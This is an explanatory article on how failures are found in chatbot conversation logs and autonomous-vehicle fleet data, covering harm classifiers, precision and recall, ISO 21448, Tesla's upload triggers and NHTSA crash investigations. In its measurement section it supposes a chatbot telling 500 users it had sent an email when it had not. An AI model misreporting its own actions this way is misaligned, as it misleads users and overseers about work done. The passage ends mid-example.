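# Predefined harm classifiers versus open-ended discovery in conversation log mining

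## Selecting and naming failures in vehicle and chatbot logs

Conversation log mining is the search of recorded chats between people and a chatbot for cases in which something went wrong. Carmakers do much the same with the sensor recordings of their fleets. In both fields, engineers must first decide how they will recognise a failure. They can write a list and look for matches. A harm classifier, for example, is a model that scores a message or a whole conversation against harm categories that its makers wrote in advance. A car that uploads video whenever a listed condition occurs works the same way. Engineers can also use open-ended discovery, which does not require a failure to match a type named in advance. For instance, they can cluster similar conversations and read the conversations in each cluster.

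A predefined list of failures takes little work to apply and gives counts that a company can compare from month to month, but it covers only failures that somebody has already thought of. An open-ended search can find unexpected failures, though it usually takes more work per record and its results are harder to count.

### Why nobody reads all the records

An autonomous vehicle with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) generates up to 1 GB of raw data per second, according to *The Smart Black Box* (2019). At that rate, an hour of driving produces 3.6 terabytes, which would take about 80 hours to upload over a steady 100-megabit-per-second connection. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) repeats an older estimate of about 4,000 GB per vehicle per day. Both figures are rough, and a customer's car with fewer sensors records less. But even if they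 are ten times too high, the car still records data far faster than it can send it.

The car therefore discards most of its data. The recorder in *The Smart Black Box* assigns each frame of data a value, weighs that value against the frame's size to decide how much to compress it, and queues the result. When storage runs out, it deletes the lowest-value data first. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), a later version that looks for anomalies in video, suggests that with rapid upload the sorting could happen after the data leave the car. Somebody would still have to decide which data to look at. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, list the protection of personal data, along with storage and bandwidth, as a limit on what a manufacturer can collect from customers' cars.

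Unlike vehicle logs, chat logs are small enough for a provider to store in large numbers, but reviewers have limited time to read them. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and each takes two minutes to review, one reviewer can read 240 in an eight-hour shift, so the provider would need more than 41,000 reviewers. Language models can do some of the reading, but each conversation costs money to process, and somebody still has to specify what to look for. Privacy also limits review, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products, which gives a provider good reason to keep its staff from browsing.

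### Selection and naming

Any search of such records has two steps: selecting which records the company keeps or examines, and naming the type of failure, if any, that each examined record shows. Engineers can use a predefined list for each step or leave it open, independently of the other. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Naming fixed in advance | Naming left open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection fixed in advance | A car uploads video after every hard braking. A labeller picks one of twelve listed causes. | A car uploads video after every hard braking. An engineer watches it and describes in her own words what went wrong. |
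| Selection left open | A provider draws 1,000 chats at random. A classifier assigns each to one of eight listed harms or to "no harm". | A provider draws 1,000 chats at random. A reader writes down anything that looks wrong. |

A search is only partly open-ended if it clusters conversations that a harm classifier has already flagged. It may well find new kinds of problems in those conversations, but it will miss any in the conversations the classifier did not flag.

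Mistakes at selection are also harder to repair than mistakes at naming. A colleague can relabel a video if the first labeller picks the wrong cause, but the car overwrites any stretch of driving that its software doesn't select. A trigger classifier, a small on-board model that scores sensor data for one named object or situation, therefore determines much of what engineers can later study. The loss is less immediate with chats, since an unselected conversation may stay in storage until the provider deletes it.

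A model that can answer only with listed types will mislabel any type that isn't on the list. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) gives the example of a model that learned only handwritten zeros and ones, which will label a two as a zero or a one, possibly with high confidence. A harm classifier may well label an unlisted failure "no harm", in which case the failure is not flagged.

### Measuring a search

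Suppose that a chatbot provider handles 100,000 conversations in a day. Its staff have written a taxonomy, which is a list of named failure types with definitions, and one entry reads "tells the user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine". A classifier gives every conversation a score between 0 and 1 for that entry. The staff choose a threshold, here 0.8, and the classifier flags whatever scores above it. On this day it flags 300 conversations, a flag rate of 0.3%. Reviewers read those 300 and find that 150 really contain dangerous advice. Suppose too that the true number for the whole day is 200. Then:

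- Precision, the share of flagged records that are real cases, is 150 / 300 = 50%.
- Recall, the share of all real cases that the search finds, is 150 / 200 = 75%.
- Prevalence, how often the behaviour occurs in all traffic, flagged or not, is 200 / 100,000 = 0.2%.

If the staff lower the threshold to 0.5, the classifier might flag 1,000 conversations, 180 of them real cases. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 18%. The flag rate would more than triple, and so would the reviewers' reading, even though the chatbot's behavior hadn't changed. The flag rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot goes wrong.

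The 200 in the example is hard to determine. Reviewers can work out precision from the flagged conversations alone, but recall also depends on the 50 cases the classifier missed. Those are scattered among 99,700 unflagged conversations, about one in every 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 40% chance of containing even one. Measuring recall therefore takes a lot of reviewing, and a company can easily publish flag rates and precision without it.

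Even with better sampling for this entry, the provider could still miss failures that the taxonomy doesn't list. Suppose that on the same day the chatbot told 500 users it had sent an email for them when it had sent nothing, and the taxonomy has no entry for this. Precision, recall and prevalence would not change, because each is measured for one listed type. The provider could reach 100% recall on every entry and still miss all 500 false claims.

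### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with this gap directly. It covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. One example in ISO 21448 is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included that sign in the specification. In another, automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off such behaviour a "triggering condition". This term is easily confused with a "trigger" in fleet data collection, which is a condition checked on board that causes the car to keep and upload a stretch of data.

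The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

- Area 1: known, not hazardous
- Area 2: known, hazardous
- Area 3: unknown, hazardous
- Area 4: unknown, not hazardous

A scenario counts as hazardous if it causes the vehicle to behave hazardously. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers have to treat the two hazardous areas differently. For Area 2, which contains known scenarios, developers evaluate the risk and modify the function until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable. They cannot do that for Area 3, because nobody has described its scenarios. Instead, they have to argue statistically that the remaining risk is probably low, based on enough representative testing with few enough surprises.

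Engineers try to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios because once they have found one, they can fix it or at least quantify its risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), whose title uses the standard's usual abbreviation, gives minimising this set as the goal because fewer unknown hazardous scenarios means lower risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as reducing the set until no unreasonable risk remains.

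Having fewer scenarios in an area does not necessarily mean lower risk, however. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on severity and frequency. A team could move a hundred rare scenarios out of Area 3 and still leave one that occurs every week.

No one can empty Area 3 by working through a catalogue, either. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of scenarios that a vehicle may meet "virtually infinite". The procedure in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) combines a system's intended operating conditions with potential triggering conditions. Its first pass adds only one triggering condition at a time, which makes the cause of any hazard easy to identify but would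 miss a hazard that requires both low sun and a wet road.

Some unknown hazards will therefore reach customers, and ISO added a clause on the operation phase in the 2022 edition. Developers must define a process for field monitoring before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues write that an on-board monitor can capture scenarios in which an emergency system reacted, the driver unexpectedly took over, or the vehicle ended in a "minimal risk condition", a state it enters to reduce risk when it cannot complete the trip. In the table's terms, such a monitor fixes selection in advance and can leave naming open. It can detect some Area 3 hazards, because a driver may take over for a reason nobody had listed, but it misses any hazard to which neither the driver nor the car reacted.

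The four areas apply to chatbots only by analogy. ISO excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, but deliberate misuse is a large part of what chatbot providers worry about. The text may also change. According to the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a second edition entered the working-draft stage in July 2026. Its scope is so far the same.

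### Three meanings of "unknown"

Two people can agree that a failure was unknown but mean different things by "unknown". For example, a fleet's list of situations might include "cyclist in the car's path".

The mildest case is a new instance of a listed type, such as when the fleet records a cyclist it hasn't recorded before, riding an ordinary bicycle in daylight. A decent classifier should catch it, and a miss lowers its recall.

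A listed type can also turn up in an unfamiliar form: a cyclist at night, on a recumbent bicycle, towing a trailer. The list has the right entry, but the classifier learned that entry from upright riders in daylight. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, write it with X for the input and C for its label:

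P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), while P_test(C | X) = P_train(C | X)

The inputs have changed since training, but the rule that determines their correct labels has not. A comparable case in chat logs might be a request for help with fraud, written in slang that the training data barely covered. The remedy is better training data for an existing category.

The last case is a kind of failure that no entry in the current taxonomy describes, and only this case is an unknown failure type in the strict sense. For example, a mattress slides off the roof of the van ahead, but the list contains only road users. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift for the appearance of classes that a model did not see in training. More pictures of cyclists will not help here. Somebody has to notice that an entry is missing and write it.

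Whether a failure type counts as known or unknown depends on how coarse the taxonomy's entries are. "Obstacle in lane" would have covered the mattress. A taxonomy with the single entry "something went wrong" would leave no type unknown, but it would be useless for naming failures. The answer also depends on the date. ISO allows for this, noting that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's lifecycle. To show that a list could not have caught a failure, one needs the list's wording at the time.

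Wang and colleagues compared methods for detecting unfamiliar images. One method, Outlier Exposure, trains a model on real examples of things outside its categories. It scored almost perfectly on several small benchmarks but struggled on large ones. The researchers attribute much of its success on the small benchmarks to overlap between the outliers in training and those in the test. In effect, the method relied on a predefined list of what unfamiliar things look like. Some scoring rules that need no such examples held up better on the large benchmarks. These tests used photographs, so the results are at most a warning about using such detectors on fleet video or chats.

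*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses "unknown unknowns" in another sense, for inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence, such as white dogs in an image classification task. This sense depends on the model's confidence, not on whether a type is missing from a predefined list. If "dog" is on the list, a misread white dog is an unfamiliar form of a listed type. These errors still matter for selection, because a search that sends people only the records on which a model is unsure will miss all of them.

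Three questions apply to any actual search, whether it uses Tesla's upload triggers or OpenAI's audits of ChatGPT traffic. What did it find? Given how it selected and named its records, what could it not have found, however well it ran? How good is the evidence for each answer?

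## Tesla's upload triggers and the crashes they left out

Tesla holds a patent on a method for finding rare objects and situations in its cars' camera footage. Andrej Karpathy, who was head of AI at Tesla, describes the method in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025). Each car runs small classifiers for things that engineers have listed and uploads the footage that matches. Tesla filed the European application in September 2019, and the patent office granted it in May 2025 as EP 3 850 549 B1.

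Tesla's upload triggers are meant to collect training data. The neural network that interprets a car's camera images learns from examples, and some kinds of examples are rare. To adapt one of Karpathy's cases, a company may have many pictures of people riding bicycles but very few of a bicycle on the back of a car.

A patent describes a design but does not prove that anyone has deployed it. This one also includes many optional variants, so it doesn't show which, if any, Tesla's cars use. Later talks by Tesla's engineers are better evidence of that.

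### From a weak case to an upload

The process starts when somebody notices a weakness. Karpathy's main example is a driving network that has trouble with tunnel exits. Engineers gather pictures of tunnel exits and of other things, and a person labels them. Karpathy mentions needing only 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, whereas a full driving network may need millions.

So few examples can be enough because the classifier does not start from raw pixels. A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns the output of the previous layer into a new list of numbers. The engineers run every labelled picture through a copy of the driving network and take the numbers from an intermediate layer, such as the second to last. They then train a small classifier to separate tunnel exits from everything else using only those numbers. It may be a support vector machine, a standard method that finds a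 boundary between two groups of points. In its simplest form the trained classifier is a list of weights and an offset:

score(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here x is the image, h(x) is the list of numbers from the intermediate layer, w is the list of weights and b is the offset. In one of Karpathy's examples the layer produces 1,024 numbers, so the whole classifier is 1,024 weights plus b. The car has to compute h(x) to drive anyway, so the classifier adds very little work.

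The engineers can train several versions on different layers and compare them on pictures they held back from training. A later layer is accurate enough for some cases, but others need an earlier one.

Next they choose a threshold. Scores run from -1 to 1, and with a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.7 counts as a likely tunnel exit. They can also restrict uploads to at most one every 30 minutes, to times after the car has been driving for 20 minutes, to dawn and dusk, or to the highest-scoring image from one location in the last ten minutes. Several of these conditions keep the car from sending near-duplicates.

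Tesla can then send the classifier to its cars wirelessly without changing the driving software. Karpathy writes that a classifier for cobblestone roads could begin gathering images within minutes. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time. If its map shows a tunnel nearby, the car can switch on the classifier for tunnel exits.

When an image passes the threshold and meets the conditions, the car uploads it along with data such as the score, location, time and speed. A person, or a larger and more accurate model, checks whether it shows a tunnel exit. Engineers label the confirmed images, add them to the training data, retrain the driving network and send the new version to the fleet. The old trigger classifiers may then expire, because their weights were fitted to the old network's intermediate outputs.

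In this design, the selection criteria and the names are both fixed in advance. The car selects images that resemble a listed case, and the reviewer mainly confirms or rejects the name attached to each image.

### What a trigger classifier misses

Someone has to think of a case before a car can look for it. One of the patent's claims covers classifiers built on "an identified improvement need", which fairly describes how a case gets onto the list. For example, if nobody at the company has thought of mattresses falling off vans, nobody will collect the first hundred pictures of it happening.

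A broad entry such as Karpathy's "an obstacle in the road" might still catch the mattress, if a classifier trained on tyres, ladders and branches also gives it a high score. But some failures involve no unusual object. If a car brakes hard on an empty road, the image may look exactly like thousands of others in which the car drove normally.

The design does include one signal that could pick up such failures, which is whether an autonomous driving feature was recently disengaged. Drivers often take over because something is going wrong, and it can be something no engineer has listed. But the patent's main claim still requires an image to score above the threshold for a listed object. A recent takeover appears only as an additional condition, so it narrows the search.

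A second limit is that the classifier receives only h(x), so two images with the same h(x) get the same score, however different they look to a person. A network trained to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians may not preserve the difference between a wet road and an icy one, and if that difference is lost by the intermediate layer, no choice of classifier weights can recover it.

This is most likely to cause trouble where the driving network is weak, which is also where engineers most want data. But an intermediate layer usually carries more information than the final output (in Karpathy's example, 64 numbers against 32), and the engineers can go back as far as the first layer. A network may also get tunnel exits wrong in its final output even though its intermediate numbers for them are quite distinctive. Testing on held-back pictures would show whether they are distinctive for tunnel exits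 like the ones the engineers already have, but not for very different ones.

Karpathy includes a partial remedy for missed images. If enough cars near one place have uploaded footage for the same classifier, the server can tell other cars nearby to upload theirs even when their scores are low. A car that passes a tyre at an awkward angle can still contribute a picture. This should improve recall for listed types, and it might bring in something unlisted by luck. But it only works if the classifier has already fired in several cars at that spot.

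The patent gives no precision or recall for any classifier. Karpathy expects some uploads to be wrong and suggests that staff can quickly discard them. For rare objects, they could have many to discard. Suppose a million cars each drive for an hour a day and score one image per second, producing 3.6 billion scores a day. A classifier that wrongly matches one image in a million would produce 3,600 false matches a day, before any limit on uploads. If 400 of the day's images showed the object and the classifier caught them all, its precision would be 10%.

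That may be acceptable for collecting training data, since the engineers need plenty of tunnel exits but can do without most of those the fleet passes. But the number of uploads, like any flag rate, is a poor measure of prevalence. With the 30-minute limit, a car that passes four tunnel exits in half an hour uploads at most one.

### The 221 triggers of 2021 and Tesla's later accounts

In a talk at CVPR 2021, a computer vision conference, Karpathy said Tesla had 221 triggers, all manually implemented and running on a fleet of about a million cars, according to *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The dataset for that year's version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, held one million 10-second videos with six billion labelled objects. Over seven rounds, Tesla's engineers ran the models in shadow mode (making predictions without controlling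 the car), adjusted the triggers and retrained the models.

One million 10-second videos come to about 2,800 hours. If each of the million cars drove for one hour a day, the whole dataset would equal less than 0.3% of a single day's driving. The choice of triggers therefore strongly influenced what the network learned from.

The figure of 221 triggers is old and comes from a summary of a talk. It is higher than the 100 classifiers that a car might store in Karpathy's patent, but the two numbers don't conflict. The patent's number is only an example, and a manually implemented trigger could be a simple rule or a comparison between two sensors instead of a trained classifier.

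Engineers wrote the triggers one at a time, whatever form they took. Dynamically Typed suggests "inactive traffic lights on the back of a moving truck" as a possible 222nd trigger. The suggestion illustrates how the list grows, since somebody had to come across such a truck before proposing the trigger.

In his October 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, listed "explicit triggers or small neural networks targeting specific scenarios" among the ways Tesla collects data (Elluswamy, 2025). This closely matches the patent and is much better evidence of what Tesla does, because it comes from the head of the team. He did not give a count or a list of scenarios. He also mentioned comparing what the model predicted with what happened, a method that doesn't require anyone to name the scenario first. In his June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational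 Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he still described mining the fleet for "corner case data" but skipped the details (Elluswamy, 2026).

Tesla's driving software has changed a good deal since Karpathy's application. Elluswamy explains that a single large network now turns video into steering and acceleration, without an explicit step that detects vehicles and road boundaries. A trigger classifier could presumably use this network's intermediate layers too, but it is unclear from his talks whether Tesla's small networks do this or process the video separately. If they process it separately, the driving network's features would not limit them.

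One could object that the missing cases don't matter, because a network trained on a long enough list of rare cases will generalise to them. Elluswamy offers some support for this. He says Tesla had trained on no Chinese data when it first shipped its software in China, and he showed videos of the car backing up a long way on a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. These are selected examples from the company that sells the software, but they suggest that a network can cope with situations nobody listed.

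Still, a network that handles most unlisted situations will fail in some, and engineers need to know which ones. Elluswamy says a car can drive safely for a year and then have one problem that stops the whole programme. Good generalisation makes such failures rarer but also harder to find.

The same triggers affect testing. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy explains that a random sample of driving would be mostly "boring highway driving", so Tesla also uses its data-collection methods to build a more balanced test set. But if no trigger covers a scenario, it may be missing from both the training data and the test set, and then a good test score wouldn't show how well the software handles it. Tesla also replays old failures with new software and alters recorded scenes, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in. Both methods depend on someone having already recorded the failure or imagined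 the danger.

### Footage that the car does not keep

Karpathy's patent covers which data a car retains and transmits, but not what happens to the rest or how soon. The car can't keep the rest for long. According to Elluswamy, the cars have seven or eight 5-megapixel cameras. At 30 frames per second and one byte per pixel, these would produce roughly 1 GB per second, about as much as an autonomous vehicle with lidar. Even if the car compressed this a hundredfold, it would fill a one-terabyte drive in about a day of driving.

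Tesla could not store everything on its servers either. Elluswamy calls 500 years of driving "more data than we could ever store on our clusters".

A new trigger cannot search footage that the car has already overwritten. Suppose Tesla's engineers learn in June that its cars react badly to mattresses on the road, and send out a trigger that day. The fleet will upload footage of mattresses it meets from then on, but the engineers cannot find out how many it met in May, or whether a software update in April made the reaction worse. If the fleet meets ten mattresses a year, they will wait about five weeks on average for the next one. A chatbot provider that has kept its old conversations could run a new classifier over them the same day.

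A large fleet shortens the wait for a rare case because, as Karpathy points out, one of many vehicles in many different environments is more likely to come across it. The lost footage hardly matters for cobblestones, but it does matter for events that are rare even across a million cars, such as serious crashes.

### Crashes that sent Tesla no data

Nobody outside Tesla keeps a list of the tunnel exits its cars drove past, so there is no way to check how many the triggers missed. Crashes are easier to check because they also leave police reports, customer complaints and news stories. Tesla's crash notification serves a different purpose from its training data collection but works similarly, with the car sending data when an event on board meets a condition.

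The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined this system in its Autopilot investigation EA22002, which it closed in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely receives data only for crashes with "pyrotechnic deployment". In these crashes, the car sets off a protective device such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a hood mechanism that softens the impact on a pedestrian. To send data, the car also needs a mobile connection and an antenna that survived the crash.

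NHTSA found in federal crash data for 2021 that airbags deployed in 18% of police-reported crashes, so a trigger that depended on airbags alone would miss about 82% of them.

The 18% is not the recall of Tesla's crash reporting, because it covers cars of all makes and Tesla's condition includes more than airbags. The word "largely" also implies that some other crashes are reported too. Many Autopilot crashes happen at highway speed, where airbags probably deploy more often than in an average collision.

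On the other hand, many crashes are never reported to the police. In the notes on its safety statistics, Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Airbags presumably deploy less often in those crashes, so the share of all crashes with an airbag deployment is likely below 18%. The figure is best taken as a sign that a search based on airbags leaves out most collisions.

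Most of the collisions the trigger leaves out will be mild, and a company might reasonably spend its time on the others. A lost connection or a broken antenna is more worrying, because it can keep Tesla from learning of a severe crash that did set off the airbags. NHTSA states that Tesla is not aware of every Autopilot crash, "even for severe crashes".

NHTSA's investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telematics had not reported. The agency published no count of these crashes, so readers can't calculate from the report what share Tesla missed. Most of the other carmakers NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers filing a claim after a crash, which is surely less complete than Tesla's telematics.

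### What investigators found by reading the crashes

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of the same investigation, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

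- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

The investigators selected crashes by a fixed rule, which required an allegation that Autopilot was in use. They were much more open in how they named patterns. The investigation began with Teslas hitting first responders' vehicles, but the investigators described further patterns as they found them in video, data logs and other records.

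A list of road objects would not cover the last group of crashes. In these, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. The problem was what the driver believed the car was doing, so the road ahead may have looked ordinary.

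In the frontal crashes, at least, there was an object for Tesla's triggers to detect. For 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. A trigger for obstacles could well have uploaded the footage, and a labeller could have correctly marked the obstacle. But the finding that mattered to NHTSA was that Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive enough to brake, and a labeller whose task is to draw boxes around obstacles has no way to record that.

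Tesla's main response was a recall. In December 2023, before NHTSA closed the investigation, Tesla filed a defect report covering all its models with Autopilot and promised better driver warnings. It conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls may not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role, and it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

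NHTSA's review still depended partly on Tesla's data. For 510 of the 956 crashes, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had videos and logs for only some. These crashes came from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order, and a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. If Tesla's system missed a crash, NHTSA could still learn of it from a complaint or the press, but had fewer ways to find out. Across both parts of the review, NHTSA classified 131 crashes as indeterminate.

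### Disputes over Tesla's crash data since 2024

A more recent NHTSA investigation concerned Actually Smart Summon, a feature that moves a Tesla with nobody in the driver's seat. Electrek reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026 after identifying 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. None of the reported incidents involved an airbag deployment or a tow truck, so a trigger based on airbag deployment would have missed all 97 crashes. Almost all the crashes caused only minor damage, and the incidents made up a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions.

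NHTSA is also investigating crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which still requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) reports that Tesla described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. If so, Tesla failed to report some crashes it had data on because nobody had labelled them in a way that a later search could use.

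One of the nine crashes in that investigation was fatal. It happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. NHTSA does not give the reason for the delay, so we can't yet attribute it to the telematics or the labelling. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

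Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A trigger classifier that uses the driving network's features might also have trouble in these cases. If glare has kept the vehicle ahead out of those features, a classifier for "stopped vehicle in glare" has little information to detect it with. Crash triggers have gaps, but they have the advantage of using impact sensors, which don't depend on the cameras.

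NHTSA has since asked for records that do not depend on what the car detected. In July 2026, its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) told Tesla to supply data on all US crashes in reduced visibility in which FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash. A crash qualifies even if the only evidence of poor visibility is a later assessment or a customer's allegation. NHTSA also wants the true and false positives and negatives for two versions of Tesla's visibility software, along with their thresholds. With these, NHTSA could calculate precision and recall on Tesla's test data, although recall on the road might differ. Tesla's answer was due on August 12.

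How Tesla counts crashes also affects its public safety claims. It publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with the US average, counting crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. Koopman objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the figures for human drivers also include cars towed without an airbag deployment. This difference probably causes a systematic undercount of Tesla's crashes in the comparison.

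Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated this criticism in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to NHTSA and added another about timing. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active at the moment of the crash or in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a collision, the crash counts as an FSD crash under NHTSA's rule but as a human-driven one under Tesla's. The senators also note that Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage and damaged equipment can affect which events it captures.

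Tesla argues that its method filters the data as little as possible and that some assumptions are unavoidable because its records differ from the government's. It accepts that these assumptions could push the US average up or down, but maintains that the safety benefit of FSD is large regardless. The point about unreported crashes is fair, since they make human drivers look safer than they are. But Koopman objects to a mismatch that works in Tesla's favour, and saying that errors can go either way does not answer that objection. It is harder to say how much the mismatch changes the result without crash counts that use the same definition on both sides.

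Tesla's uploads also contain failures that no crash count would include. The U.S. Senate letter cites Reuters interviews with former Tesla data labellers who had watched videos of cars that nearly struck children, failed to avoid a construction zone or did not pull over for emergency vehicles. These accounts are second-hand and don't show how common such incidents are. Near misses are left out of federal crash reporting and don't deploy airbags, so something else caused those videos to reach the labellers, perhaps a listed scenario or a driver who grabbed the wheel.

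## Vehicle searches based on disagreement and novelty

A trigger for tunnel exits finds only tunnel exits, but some of Tesla's triggers are less specific. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the 200-odd triggers also covered inconsistent results between two cameras or between the cameras and the radar. These triggers detect a symptom without specifying its cause, which might be glare, a dirty lens, an overturned lorry or something no engineer has thought of.

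A fleet can find events that its engineers didn't list. An object classifier would miss a car that brakes hard on an empty road, but a rule such as "upload whenever the car slows by more than 5 metres per second squared" catches the event whatever caused it. Hard braking is a symptom, and an angry reply from a user can serve as a similar one in chat logs. Engineers still have to write the rules, which will miss any failure that shows none of the listed symptoms, but a short list of symptoms can cover many causes.

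### Disagreement between models, drivers and sensors

In shadow mode, a driving model makes predictions without controlling the car. Shapiro's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs* describes how Tesla logged the model's mistakes in 2021 so that engineers could build a training set from them. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose this way of selecting data from mass-produced cars.

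To detect a mistake, the car compares the model's prediction with another source. According to TechTalks, Tesla used the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Suppose the new model predicts that the car will hold 60 km/h for the next two seconds, but the driver brakes to 40. If the threshold is a gap of 10 km/h, the car saves the clip. The driver may have braked for a mattress on the road, in which case the car has recorded it even though mattresses were not on any list of things to look for.

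Sensors can also disagree. If the camera puts the vehicle ahead at 40 metres and the radar puts it at 70, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can save the data without working out which. A flickering detection is a disagreement between successive outputs of one network, as when it detects a lorry in one frame, misses it in the next and detects it again in the third. Hard braking is even simpler to detect, since the car only has to compare its own deceleration with a threshold. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) classes shadow mode as an error-based trigger, meaning one that responds to a gap between expected and observed behaviour. It distinguishes this type from simple rules on raw signals and from triggers for recognisable things such as objects.

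Many disagreements are harmless. A driver may slow down to read a street sign, or make a turn into a petrol station that the model had no basis for predicting. *Arguing Machines* (2017), an early study, used disagreement between two driving systems to find unusual cases and to estimate whether a transfer of control was about to happen. It made the convenient assumption that every transfer was a case the human could handle better, although drivers also take over for other reasons, such as wanting to leave the highway.

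A company can also lose a source of disagreement by removing a sensor. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that Tesla decided in 2021 to drop radar. A car without radar can't detect a mismatch between radar and camera. It can still compare cameras with overlapping views, but fog or low sun may well affect both cameras.

### Errors that the driver and the model share

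If the driver and the model both overlook a pedestrian, their behaviour matches and shadow mode records nothing, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

A driver and a driver-assistance system can both fail to react to a hazard, with serious results, as in the frontal crashes from NHTSA's Autopilot investigation. While neither reacted, comparing them would have shown no disagreement. Each crash left evidence, but if the other vehicle had moved out of the way in time, the same failure might have left none.

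Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to compare with. Instead, a model called the Critic flags "suboptimal driving behavior" in the fleet's logs (Waymo, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Waymo then generates better alternatives for those events, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. A later Waymo post (2026) describes the Critic as detecting undesirable behaviour in simulation and on the road.

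"Suboptimal" is a very broad symptom, but in practice it means whatever the Critic has learned to score badly. Waymo builds the Critic and the driving model from the same foundation model, so if that model can't distinguish a flooded underpass from a wet road, both may treat the water as safe to drive through. The Critic may have an advantage because it can examine the log after the event and check whether the car got stuck. Waymo doesn't report the Critic's precision or recall, so outsiders can't judge how much it misses.

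### Searching by a model's uncertainty

Active learning uses a model to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. The usual method is uncertainty sampling, which *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) describes as choosing the samples with the lowest confidence or the highest entropy. For a model that assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to its categories, entropy is

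H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model has to choose between car, lorry and bus. If it gives them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.16 bits. If it gives them 40%, 35% and 25%, the entropy is about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. The image then goes to a labeller, without anyone having to say in advance what might confuse the model.

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, tested a version of this on driving data at Waymo. They used 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, kept the labels for 10% of the training scenes and treated the rest as unlabelled. They trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting weights. For each object, they calculated the variance of the five detection scores, counting a missed detection as zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 give a variance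 of 0.18, while five scores of 0.9 give zero.

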